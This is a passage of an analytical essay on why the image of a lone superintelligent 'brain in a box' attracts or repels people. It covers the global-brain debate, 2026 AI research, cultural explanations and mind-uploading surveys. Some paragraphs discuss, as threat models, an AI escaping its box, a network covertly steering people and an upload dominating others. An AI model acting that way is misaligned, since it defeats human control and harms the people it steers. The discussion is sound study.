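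The same interview gives a fuller account of the global brain. Heylighen means everyone on the planet together with their computers, sensors and other devices, in so far as these help to process information. He thought that much of it already existed, and named Wikipedia, recommendation systems and smartphones as the technologies doing most to build it. Its intelligence would show in the quality of the solutions it offered, which would eventually be far better than any one person could find. It would not need to concentrate on one thing at a time, as a conscious mind does, because billions of people and machines can work on many problems in parallel. (Whether this picture appeals to more people than the brain in a box is a separate question.)

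Heylighen did accept a kind of singularity, a transition to a much higher level of intelligence fairly soon, but he did not expect autonomous superintelligent computers or progress at nearly infinite speed. He thought growth would follow an S-shaped curve that rises steeply, becomes steady and then levels off, and he felt that the steady part had begun around 2000. He therefore applied diminishing returns to the network as well as to the brain in a box. Diminishing returns are a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion in either, but they do little to show that a network would outdo a single machine.

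### Goertzel's reply

Goertzel agreed that a global brain was emerging but thought it would be a transitional stage. In H+ Magazine he predicted that somebody, possibly his own team, would build an AI with human-level ability on a fairly modest network of computers, with the internet as a background resource. That AI would join the global brain and make it much more intelligent. Eventually some AIs would leave human society behind after using it to get started. They would advance in ways nobody could understand, while AIs that stayed connected to people would advance at a pace people could follow.

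This reply is consistent with much of Heylighen's first step. An intelligent machine may well need the world to develop, but that doesn't mean it will always need people to connect it to the world. Children depend entirely on adults for years, but most eventually live on their own.

Heylighen still disagreed. He said that the knowledge on the internet mattered more than the AI in the middle, and that the machine could not solve many real problems without trillions of pieces of human data. His example was IBM's question-answering system Watson, which would have been little use without facts gathered by millions of people. Goertzel answered that Watson only looked things up, whereas a real artificial mind would question what it read and come up with its own ideas. Neither could prove his case in 2011, when no machine did what Goertzel described.

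### The AI systems of 2026

Language models are closer to what Hanson and Heylighen expected than to Yudkowsky's first prototype on a laptop processor. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies train them in giant data centres. After the 2011 debate, Hanson wrote that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources" and only slightly to improvements in general design. He may have undervalued design, which has also improved, but he was right that content and computing power would matter a great deal.

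One of the best-known results of 2026 also came from a group rather than a lone mind. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. The agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. This looks more like a research institute than a brain in a box. It isn't quite Heylighen's global brain, which includes everybody with a smartphone, because one company ran all the agents. It best fits Goertzel's intermediate stage, in which machine minds that learned from human knowledge do some of their work without us.

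The dispute over credit bears on Hanson's claim that ideas leak. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for the case with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). Whoever is right, at least two groups were within about ten weeks of each other, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario needs one project to get far ahead of the others.

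Isolation is the part of the image that best matches current practice. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access. This isolation can be a sensible safety measure whether or not it limits what the system can learn. But the model still learns about the world, because its developers train it on a huge amount of human writing.

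This arrangement doesn't fully fit either view. A language model isn't the isolated mind in the image, since nearly everything it knows came from people. But Heylighen thought intelligence needed constant live interaction, and written records of other people's experience have apparently replaced a good deal of it. Mathematics may be the easiest case, because a computer can check a proof without outside information. Running a hospital would be a harder test of his argument. The Navier–Stokes agents also fall well short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, since mathematics is only one field. They are evidence about how machines become capable, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would look like.

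Self-improvement is the least settled part of the image. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) says that AI systems are starting to build themselves, and that people in the field commonly expect superintelligence soon after AI research is fully automated. It argues that automating the research would not be enough. If that argument is wrong, the feedback Yudkowsky describes could still produce a sudden rise, but it would probably begin inside a large company with thousands of agents already at work.

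None of this refutes Byrnes's forecast, which concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built, but it does count against his view of language models. He expected them to remain useful research aids, like programming software and search engines, and in 2026 such systems were doing the research themselves. They might therefore find his simpler method before any small team does. Byrnes considered that possibility in 2025 and wasn't sure that it mattered, since the danger he worries about would come afterwards. It matters a good deal for the accuracy of the image, because the discovery would then come from a large company's data centres rather than a basement.

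## Why might the image attract some people and repel others?

Films and newspaper illustrations still show a lone mind in a machine, although AI has developed in large companies' data centres, so the image's appeal can't depend only on its accuracy. Critics have traced that appeal to religion, pride in intelligence and a wish to escape the body. The image may also just make a good story. Most of these critics were writing about the singularity or mind uploading in general, and they mostly studied futurists' words instead of asking audiences. Their explanations are therefore guesses about audiences, although researchers could test some of them.

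### Religious inheritance

In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writings, such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer because of evil forces, but God will soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom where people will live for ever in glorified bodies. Geraci finds the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, people suffer because their bodies make them learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Evolution will soon free them by producing machines that can hold their minds, an outcome as certain as God's plan in the older texts. Nearly all these authors reject the God of the Bible, but Geraci thinks the old promises give their books cultural authority. If so, the books should appeal most in countries with a Jewish or Christian heritage.

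He uses Japan as a comparison. In Shinto, sacred power, or *kami*, can be present in trees, rocks and manufactured objects as well as in people. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist sculpture that some people prayed to it. The engineer Minoru Asada says that Japanese people see a soul in everything, even a drinking glass, and so can regard a machine as "a friend or partner". In this tradition a robot can be sacred as a physical object, and people don't have to leave their bodies to share in that sacredness.

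These stories don't show what most Japanese people think. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, but as Geraci points out, Buddhists like Mori find it in everything, and Mori has denied that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Geraci admits that the research on Japan needs "considerably more data".

Later experiments gave him partial support. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* describes two, with 669 Japanese and Dutch participants in all. On a questionnaire, the Japanese participants were more positive about robots. But on an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair robots or humans with pleasant words, both groups moderately preferred humans, and the researchers found no difference between the countries. The participants judged robots and on-screen avatars, so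 the results don't show how either group would feel about a bodiless superintelligence.

They also don't show that religion caused the difference on the questionnaire. The philosopher Makoto Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), criticises the popular theory of "techno-animism", which holds that Japan's religious background leads people to see souls in machines and feel close to them. Joi Ito, a former director of the MIT Media Lab, likes the Shinto explanation but, in the Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, adds the West's different history of industrial-scale slavery as a second cause. Slavery may fit the brain-in-a-box image better than Shinto does, because in that image the makers keep an intelligent being locked up and expect it to work for them, and everyone is afraid that it will get out.

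The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) also calls belief in superhuman AI religious, but his complaint is that believers are waiting for something without evidence, whether or not their hopes come from the Bible. He compares the belief to the cargo cults of Micronesia, where islanders who had seen wartime aircraft drop food and goods prayed for them to come back.

Geraci's explanation fits mind uploading better than it fits a brain in a box, because Kurzweil's paradise is full of immortal people and the sealed room has nobody in it. It doesn't fit uploading perfectly either, since the ancient texts promised better bodies, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to eventually give up even their robot bodies.

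The historical part of the explanation is an interpretation after the fact. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted, from studying ancient Christianity, that people would want to upload their minds. Researchers could test the part about audiences, but he would first have to specify which reaction he expects, because no survey could disprove his explanation if both attraction and rejection counted as support. Christians might be drawn to a familiar promise, or they might reject a rival version of heaven, and Geraci himself thinks transhumanism could compete with traditional religions for members.

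### Pride in intelligence

In an earlier essay, *Thinkism*, Kelly gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that an AI cleverer than any person appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. A cure for ageing would still need experiments on living cells, which can take months or years to give results. In 2017 he added that thinkism is common among "guys who like to think".

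The brain in a box has no money, friends or reputation, but it conquers the world by thinking. People who have succeeded by being clever might enjoy that idea more than people who have succeeded through patience or charm. In *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, Ito suggests a narrower audience. He calls the singularity a religion created mostly by people who had used computers to solve problem after problem that once looked too complex for a machine. If he is right, programmers should like the idea more than equally clever historians do.

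But believers may simply have reasons for their beliefs. The scenario Kelly mocks, much like Yudkowsky's, includes a few days of physical work by outside laboratories. Kelly thinks that work would take far longer, which is a disagreement about biology and engineering. Thinking is also most of the work in some subjects. Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing and nuclear fusion, but his argument would be weaker for mathematics, where a proof doesn't need a laboratory.

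In *The Problem with Intelligence*, the philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) traces this pride much further back. Aristotle argued that people with more reason were born to rule and that people who lacked it were natural slaves. European colonists later used similar arguments to justify taking other people's land. During the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits. Carl Brigham of Princeton used the results to rank races, and later admitted that his analysis was baseless. Cave worries that "intelligent" has so often meant "entitled to be in charge", and that people carry this association over to machines. He takes no position on whether intelligence tests measure something real.

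Cave finds a milder kind of pride in a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that everything civilisation has to offer "is a product of human intelligence". Some 8,000 people signed an open letter containing the same claim. Cave replies that the claim is true only if "intelligence" covers every human talent, including kindness and hard work. In the eighteenth century, many people would have put industry and thrift first. His objection applies better to the popular picture of a brain that only calculates than to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which already includes wisdom and social skills.

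Cave thinks the same history can make people afraid. Someone who believes that the cleverest should rule must either accept a cleverer machine as ruler or give up the belief. He uses this to explain why, as the researcher Kate Crawford wrote in 2016, the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence were affluent white men. They had gained most from ranking people by intelligence and had most to lose if a machine ranked above them. People whom self-declared superiors already pushed around might worry less.

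Cave's explanation makes the clearest prediction, which pollsters can test by comparing fear of superintelligence by income, race and sex. Crawford's observation is weak evidence for it, because affluent white men probably had the loudest voices on most questions about technology, and that doesn't show how worried other people were.

Kelly's guess and Cave's also conflict. If clever people find the image flattering, they should look forward to superintelligence, but if they find it threatening, they should dread it. It isn't obvious why anyone would feel flattered by a future in which their own cleverness is worthless. A study could test both guesses by asking people how much their self-respect depends on being clever and measuring their interest, hope and fear separately. It would need to compare people with similar knowledge of AI, because programmers' answers might otherwise be attributed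 to pride when they came from being well informed.

### Escape from the body

Singularitarians profess to be materialists, who think that only physical things exist. But the scholar David Golumbia, whom the technology writer Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *The other digital dualism*, says they treat the mind as special stuff, separate from the body, much as Descartes did. Carr's main example is a 1992 interview in which the computer scientist Danny Hillis described a human being as two things, a monkey that walks around and a set of ideas, and said that the ideas were the valuable part. Carr sees both vanity and misanthropy in this view, which ranks people above all other animals because of their minds and treats their bodies as an embarrassing reminder that they are animals too.

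On this view, the image should attract people who feel that their bodies hold them back and repel people who enjoy having a body. Some futurist writing fits this prediction. Geraci quotes Moravec calling the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about a person's death, whereas most mourners would name something else.

One of Carr's readers objected, pointing out that the view is known as substrate independence, meaning that a mind doesn't depend on the particular material of the brain. That view doesn't require a soul. A materialist can think of a mind as like a song, which can move from vinyl to tape but can't exist without some physical recording. Another reader, Seth Finkelstein, compared Carr's argument to old attacks on Darwin, whose opponents could have asked what self-hatred would make a man call himself an animal. Diagnosing the people who hope a mind can run on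 a computer doesn't show whether it can. A third reader complained of a straw man, and Golumbia replied that Kurzweil leads the movement and does write this way.

The charge of hating the body is also weaker than the charge of dualism. Hillis said in the same interview that he would gladly "go into a new body" and last 10,000 years, so he wanted a body that lasted. According to Kelly, Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living until 2045. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci counts among the Apocalyptic AI authors, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. All three might dislike ageing and death more than they dislike having bodies.

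Only uploading, not an AI in a box, would free people from their bodies. *Artificial intelligence, extended cognition, and the narratives of cyberimmortality* suggests a connection between the two ideas. Many AI projects treat an intelligent agent as an "encapsulated" system, which pursues its goals without depending on a body or surroundings. Once people accept that a machine can think this way, they can more easily imagine a person living on as software. The article also examines the theory of the extended mind, which holds that thinking takes place partly in notebooks, tools and other things outside the skull. Some writers use this theory to argue that the body is replaceable, although it could equally support the view that a mind needs a world around it.

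Researchers could ask people how they feel about their health, appearance and eventual death, and then how they feel about uploading and about a wholly artificial mind. If Carr and Golumbia are right, people who are unhappy with their bodies should be more enthusiastic about uploading, but not necessarily about a brain in a box. Surveys have measured some of the traits that go with approval of uploading. Golumbia's claim that singularitarians are secret dualists is harder to test, because they explicitly deny it.

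### A simple story

One character with one goal is easier to imagine than an economy of machines. Hanson came close to this explanation when he called the basement scenario wonderful fiction. Kelly compares the superhuman AI to Superman, who almost certainly doesn't exist but whom nobody will forget. Kelly instead expects many hundreds of kinds of machine mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. He may be right, but that future would be harder to follow in a film.

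If simplicity is what matters, people should remember the lone mind better than a network, and they should turn the network into a single character. Goertzel described something like this in his interview with Heylighen for H+ Magazine. He said many people who heard about the global brain worried about becoming slaves of an "overmind" or parts of "the borg mind", a reference to the collective villain in *Star Trek*. Heylighen's network has no master, so these listeners had apparently added one themselves.

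A story that is easy to follow can still fail to move people. In *Can someone, anyone, make superintelligence a more concrete concept?*, the writer has watched many hours of experts discussing the danger and can't feel afraid of it, but imagining a lion charging across its enclosure frightens them immediately. Comparing superintelligence to a chess program didn't help, since it seemed laughable to extend one narrow skill to everything. A reader recommended a story in which humans think much faster than some aliens and easily outwit them, but the writer had already watched an animated version and forgotten it.

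The same writer found people's sadness and anger about losing work to AI entirely natural. Those job losses would come from many machines spreading through the economy, which is supposedly the scenario nobody can imagine. This is only one person's experience, but it suggests that people can picture a lone machine easily and still struggle to feel anything about it. Films address this by giving the machine a face or a sinister voice, which the forecast doesn't do.

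This explanation is the easiest to test. Researchers could describe a superintelligence to one group as a single mind and to another as a network, but they would have to keep its abilities and the danger the same in both versions. A week later, they could check what each group remembered and whether the description had worried them.

### Reasons for dislike

A mind alone in a box has no friends, children or colleagues, and anyone who takes it as a picture of humanity's future will probably find it bleak. Futurists themselves predict a less solitary future. Moravec promised people a "comfortable tribalism" while the machines did the work, followed by a meaningful and immortal life in cyberspace, so an objection to the solitude applies to the image and not to his forecast. Even so, one of Carr's readers had read a good deal of praise for the singularity and still had no idea what its admirers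 would do with eternity.

People may also miss bodies because they associate them with care. Another reader repeated a story about a man who insisted that "Information is just information" but became evasive when asked whether he would mind learning of his girlfriend's death from a singing telegram. The telegram would convey the same facts, but most people would want a friend to tell them in person. Geraci cites several critics who say that hopes of leaving the body discourage believers from valuing human lives and distract them from present problems, though he leaves open whether this happens.

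A machine may not need a body to win affection. In *Her*, a man falls in love with Samantha, who is only a voice. In the Japanese and Dutch experiments, a robot's body type did not affect participants' implicit preference for humans. Those experiments didn't include a machine with no visible form, so they don't show whether people respond differently to one. A better test would compare a bodiless AI that looks after people with one that only solves problems, because the AI in the popular image has no body and doesn't care for people.

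The brain in a box isn't the only image that makes people fear losing control, as Goertzel's listeners showed. Heylighen told him that people would have as much freedom in a global brain as they wanted. It would offer them a ranked list of options, like a search engine, and they could accept the first or keep looking. Goertzel still thought a well-organised intelligence might steer people without their noticing, leaving them less free even though they felt as free as before. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a serious obstacle, because companies such as Google don't reveal how they rank their results. If loss of control is what bothers people, they should dislike a powerful network about as much as a powerful single mind, but they should prefer the network if the single mind's isolation bothers them more.

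Some people avoid the subject because it frightens them, and their avoidance is easy to mistake for indifference. One LessWrong commenter replied that if depression was the right emotional response, they would rather keep some intellectual distance, and suspected many others felt the same.

The last complaint is about who gets a say. In the image, a small team in a basement makes a decision for the whole world, and nobody else appears until the machine gets out. Golumbia accuses advanced technologists, and "nearly all Googlers" in particular, of rejecting the idea that anybody else should decide where technology goes, though he offers no survey of Google's staff. Cave makes the related complaint that public discussion of AI pays too much attention to lawyers who might lose their jobs, and too little to poor people and minorities, whom automated systems are more likely to harm. Researchers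 could easily test the complaint about who decides. They could describe the same superintelligence to everyone, tell some people that a private team controls it and others that an elected body does, and compare how much each group dislikes it.

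## Who approves of putting minds in machines?

Psychologists have tested a few of these explanations using stories about mind uploading instead of superintelligence. The cognitive scientist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues at the University of Helsinki have done most of this work. They ask who finds uploading morally acceptable, which isn't the same as asking who finds it attractive.

### The scientist in the computer

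Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 people for *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* The first was a pilot with 268 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The next two took place in a temporary laboratory in a public library near Helsinki, with 160 visitors in one and 221 in the other. For the last study, 303 members of Finnish student associations answered online.

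Everyone read a short story modelled on a passage by Moravec. A scientist puts a swarm of tiny machines into his body. They replace his brain cells one at a time, while a computer takes over each cell's work. When they finish, the machines shut down, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer.

Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, nine or ten statements about what he had done, such as whether it was morally correct and whether he deserved punishment. The researchers averaged the ratings into one approval score.

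The story could distort the scores by giving people a separate reason to disapprove of its hero. *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021) prints the full text of the version used in a later study. The hero is a former professor working alone in his office in 2050. Permits for experiments on humans would take a long time to get, so he goes ahead without them. Someone with no objection to uploading could still think he should have waited, and the scale would count that as disapproval of uploading.

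The first library study was also a small framing experiment that randomly varied whether the scientist's mind ended up in a computer, an android body, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. Some versions gave the mind a body and others didn't, so the experiment comes unusually close to testing the brain-in-a-box image. Approval did not differ significantly between versions, and the researchers concluded that the destination is irrelevant. But only about 40 people read each version, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The second library study varied whether the scientist's heart stopped and whether the story described how he felt afterwards, and neither made a detectable difference.

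### Purity and disgust

Approval depended more on readers' own traits than on which version of the story they read. The researchers used two questionnaires, neither of which mentions technology. One measured concern for moral purity, with statements such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue", and the other measured how easily people were disgusted by sex, for example by the thought of overhearing strangers having sex. People who scored higher on either questionnaire disapproved more.

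Each number below is the change in approval, in points, for each one-point rise on a seven-point questionnaire, among people alike on the other traits in the analysis. The set of other traits differed a little between studies, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Science-fiction interest | Purity | Sexual disgust |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pilot (268 people) | +0.10 | −0.25 | not reported |
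| First library study (160) | +0.24 | −0.27 | not reported |
| Second library study (221) | +0.29 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| Finnish students (303) | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

In the second library study, a person who scored 6 for purity would on average approve about 1.1 points less than a similar person who scored 2, a noticeable difference on a seven-point scale. But the paper's best analysis accounted for only about a third of the variation in approval between people, and the analysis of the students accounted for 9 percent.

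Repetition is the main reason to trust these results. The researchers tested many traits, so some could look important by chance. They calculated that 12 unrelated traits, tested at the usual 5 percent threshold, have a 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent, chance of producing at least one false positive. Concern for fairness seemed to matter in the American pilot and respect for authority in the first library study, but neither result was repeated. Purity and interest in science fiction mattered in all four studies, and sexual disgust mattered in both studies that reported it. In the 2021 study, which had 1,007 new participants, sexual disgust was again the trait most closely linked to disapproval, and political conservatism did not explain the link.

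On average, people didn't find uploading very disgusting. When the researchers asked directly how disgusting or dirty the scientist's actions were, the average answer was below 3 out of 7. Fear of germs also didn't predict disapproval in the 2018 studies. The researchers guess that people who are sensitive to sexual disgust dislike seeing a person treated as an object, and that uploading may seem to treat the mind that way. *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* (Dolan, 2021) quotes Laakasuo admitting that his group "cannot make heads or tails" of the result.

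The pilot also roughly tested Kelly's theory that the singularity appeals to people who like to think. The researchers had LessWrong in mind when they added a questionnaire about how much people enjoy reasoning. Those who enjoyed it more approved more of uploading, but the link disappeared among people with similar views on purity. Perhaps some people who enjoy reasoning approve because they care less about purity, not because they are proud of their intelligence.

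### Does science fiction persuade people?

Science-fiction fans approved of uploading more in all four studies. Two other research groups found the same link. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 Americans and found more support for uploading among people who watched more science fiction. *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Thornton also found the link in an online study in 2020.

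This correlation could have several explanations. Novels and films might make uploading seem familiar and therefore acceptable, or people who already like the idea might choose stories about it. Something else, such as enthusiasm for computers, might also lead people both to science fiction and to approval. The first library study tentatively ruled out a simple version of this last explanation, because none of the six personality traits it measured, including openness to new experiences, predicted approval.

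The Helsinki questionnaire measures both how interesting people find science fiction and how much of it they consume, which makes persuasion particularly hard to isolate. Someone could score fairly high from curiosity alone. Brewer and Cuddy asked about viewing, which is closer to exposure, but viewers still choose what to watch. Fans may also be more forgiving of Henry Willington because they have encountered many fictional scientists who experiment on themselves.

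An experiment could settle much of this by randomly giving some people stories about uploading and others unrelated stories, then comparing their attitudes some weeks later. Thornton and colleagues did part of this with a website that told the stories of two uploaded characters, using clips from the television comedy *Upload* and the video game *Soma*. But all 128 participants saw the clips, so there was no comparison group to show the clips' effect.

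Interest in science fiction also helps to explain why men approved more than women in the two Finnish library studies. The gap between men and women of the same age was about 0.5 points in one study and 0.6 in the other, while men and women gave similar ratings in the American pilot. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for interest in science fiction, which means comparing men and women with the same level of interest. It remained when they controlled for religiosity.

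In the second library study, controlling for science fiction cut the gap between men and women from 0.61 points to 0.29. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but the margin of error ran from men approving 0.64 points more to women approving very slightly more, so the gap may have vanished or much of it may have remained. The result also doesn't show that science fiction caused the gap. Finnish men might read more of it because they are keener on technology in general, in which case giving women the same books would change little. The result is relevant to why futurist communities are mostly male, but approving of a fictional scientist is very different from joining a transhumanist group.

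Older people also approved less in the pilot and in both library studies, by roughly 0.2 points per decade of age. The difference disappeared once the researchers compared people with similar moral views and, in the second library study, similar sensitivity to disgust. Age could still matter, since older people may hold those views because they grew up in an earlier period.

### Death and the afterlife

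Uploading offers a way to survive the death of the body, so people who fear death might be expected to approve of it. In the second library study, each extra point of anxiety about death went with about 0.15 points more approval. When the researchers took sexual disgust into account, the link weakened to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence comes from 221 visitors to one library, and whether the link is significant depends on which other traits the analysis includes.

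In the same study, the researchers report that people who condemned suicide approved more of uploading, and they infer that people see uploading as prolonging life rather than ending it. But according to their description of the questionnaire, high scores meant approval of suicide. Unless they reversed the scores before the analysis, it was people who approved of suicide who approved more of uploading. The link also disappeared when they added their measures of moral views, so it is weak evidence for either interpretation.

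Experts disagree about whether the scientist in the story survives. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a study of experts in preserving the dead, cites a survey of philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a person and builds a copy elsewhere. About 40 percent thought the traveller died and 35 percent thought the traveller survived. In a survey of cryonicists, who have more reason than most to hope for revival, only about half felt a computer copy would be them in the ways that matter.

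Religious belief is associated with disapproval, at least in the English-speaking samples. In the American pilot, the more religious people were, the less they approved, even after the researchers controlled for purity and science fiction. In the first library study, religion did not help predict approval once they controlled for moral views, perhaps because Finland is much less religious than the United States.

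In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) compared how people with different beliefs about death rated uploading. Participants who thought that the mind ends with the body gave it an average of 4.58 out of 7. Those who were unsure gave it 4.21, and those who believed in an afterlife gave it 3.91. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so even the believers were close to neutral on average.

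Religious believers approved of mind uploading least. Geraci's theory is that uploading borrows its appeal from Jewish and Christian hopes of heaven, but if believers recognised that promise and welcomed it, they should have approved most. The result fits better with his other suggestion, that transhumanism competes with religion. It doesn't refute his history of the idea, because atheists could find the promise attractive without knowing where it came from.

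The researchers point out that having no need for a technology is a poor reason to condemn it. People with good eyesight don't think it immoral to wear glasses. Believers may therefore object for another reason, perhaps because they think only God should decide when a life ends. The researchers also suggest that believers may see the scientist's act as a kind of suicide, although in 2018 the group had argued that people don't see it that way.

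They also asked people how much they felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things. Those who felt they mattered more approved of uploading slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect inverse link. This held for believers, doubters and unbelievers. Perhaps people who expect to leave a legacy feel less need for a digital afterlife, or see the human body as sacred. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance.

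### Manipulative people

Some writers on AI safety fear that a callous person could be the first to upload their mind, gain superhuman abilities and use them to dominate everyone else. This fear led Laakasuo and colleagues to ask, in their 2021 study, whether people with antisocial traits are especially keen on uploading.

Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly recorded a prediction that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more. The link was weak, and it disappeared when they simplified their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism, a tendency to be calculating and manipulative, measured with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". It was a better predictor, and it still predicted approval when they included psychopathy and narcissism. But trying a second trait after the first has failed makes a chance finding more likely,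 so this result needs a fresh test more than the result on sexual disgust does.

The link between Machiavellianism and approval of mind uploading is also small. The researchers call it strong, but the simple correlation was 0.18. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 56 percent of people who are more manipulative than average also approve of uploading more than average, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. The correlation between sexual disgust and approval was considerably larger, at −0.32.

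Henry Willington's lack of permits may also affect the results, since manipulative people might simply be more relaxed about a scientist who ignores the rules. A version of the story in which he gets permission first would be an easy way to test this.

Approval was also higher among utilitarians, people who judge actions by their total effect on everyone's well-being. The researchers measured this by asking, for example, whether it is acceptable to push a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five workmen. Laakasuo told Dolan that most transhumanists are probably utilitarians, and that selfish people could use the same arguments to hide their motives. He added that official studies of transhumanists' views were lacking and that his own study was not about them. It would be unfair to use the study as evidence that futurists are manipulative, since probably few of the participants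 were futurists.

### Who took part

The 2021 and 2023 papers both report on the same 1,007 people, so neither independently confirms the other. Laakasuo described this group to Dolan as "more or less" a random sample of native English speakers, but according to the paper it was not a representative sample. The participants had signed up to a website that pays people to answer surveys, about 60 percent had a degree, and roughly two-thirds were atheists or agnostics. The library visitors had volunteered for psychological research. Samples like these can show which traits go together, but they are a poor guide to how many people approve.

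Thornton and colleagues asked the website's 128 visitors whether they would upload their minds if their bodies were dying, and 38 percent said they would. Just over a quarter of the 82 participants in the 2020 survey said the same. Thornton and colleagues think the public has become more favourable, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The website's visitors had also just spent over an hour, on average, with two uploaded characters.

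Studies of related technologies give some support to the Finnish and American findings. Sattler and Pietralla, in *Public attitudes towards neurotechnology*, found that women, older people and religious people were less likely to find brain-computer interfaces morally acceptable. They also found that people were more accepting of devices that treat illness than of those that improve a healthy brain. Henry is healthy as far as readers know, so a story about a dying patient might win more approval.

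Almost nothing is known about attitudes to uploading outside the West. The most closely related large survey, *Acceptance of cybernetic avatars for capability enhancement* (2026), asked 1,001 Dubai residents from six communities, including Emiratis, South Asians and Westerners, about artificial bodies that people could use to extend their abilities. Most of the proposed uses had the approval of more than 40 percent of participants, and 85 percent viewed robots positively. But a person who uses such a body still has a living brain, so the question of whether a copied mind survives does not arise.

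PsyPost's *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners* reports this difference from two studies with 1,659 people. The studies didn't examine uploading, but they are a reason not to assume that Finns and Americans represent everyone. Even between those two countries, the link between religion and approval of uploading seems to differ.

### A copied mind is not an artificial one

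Henry's story is much like the brain-in-a-box image. A lone researcher works in a private office, and the story ends with one mind, without a body, in one computer. But that mind had a childhood and a career, doesn't become superintelligent, and threatens nobody. Readers judge what a man has done to himself, whereas the superintelligence in the basement affects everyone on Earth.

People may also want uploading for reasons unrelated to AI. Thornton and colleagues asked participants to choose the three most appealing things about it from a list of thirteen. Being there for loved ones after death came first with 165 points, far ahead of greater happiness with 98. Improving one's mental abilities got only 32, and instant communication with other uploads came last with 11. Someone could long to be uploaded and still find the idea of a brain in a box horrible, because the image of superintelligence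 is all about mental ability and an artificial mind can't reunite anybody with their family.

The answers about bodies fit poorly with Carr's theory that people are drawn to uploading because they despise the flesh. Just over half of the participants wanted a physical body after uploading, and many others said it would depend on the body. Living as an avatar in a virtual world was the least popular choice, and a robot body didn't appeal to most people either. But when participants chose their three greatest worries, having no physical body ranked ninth out of thirteen, well behind mental torture and a life without meaning.

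The uploading studies barely touch on people's fear of artificial minds. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that, in nationally representative surveys, American adults became more concerned about the moral treatment of AI between 2021 and 2023 and also felt more threatened by it. A single scale from disapproval to approval couldn't record both changes. It would also miss the views of a reader who thinks Henry did nothing wrong but wouldn't want a machine like him running the power grid.

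Some of these findings may also apply to wholly artificial minds. Science-fiction fans have encountered both artificial and uploaded minds in fiction, so they might be more comfortable with both, although many of the artificial ones are hostile. The finding about fear of death is less likely to apply, because a wholly artificial mind doesn't offer anyone a way to survive. Researchers could test this by adding a version to the first library study in which the mind that wakes up in the computer has never been human.

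## How does the wider public respond to superintelligence, and does the image matter?

Pollsters have asked about superintelligence directly, so their results don't depend on stories about a copied human mind. Most of the recent polls are American, and they show that a majority of Americans expect superintelligence, fear it, and don't want companies to build it until it is known to be safe. The polls are much less informative about what people picture when they read the word. The best evidence on that comes from experiments and a large collection of metaphors.

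### What the respondents read

The most detailed poll is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted for the Future of Life Institute. The institute also organised a public call to prohibit superintelligence, published alongside the results. The firm surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and weighted their answers to match the population. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

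Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before answering questions about it. It defined the term as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", including inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing even better AI. According to the description, many researchers thought AI might go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. It also mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks".

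This description includes only one of the five parts of the brain-in-a-box image, the sudden rise. It names Meta and OpenAI as companies that intend to build superhuman AI, which rules out a small team in a basement. It doesn't describe the AI as a single mind, as bodiless or as isolated from society. Respondents may have imagined a glowing brain anyway, but nobody showed them one, so their opposition is weak evidence that the image puts people off.

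### Expecting it, fearing it and wanting it

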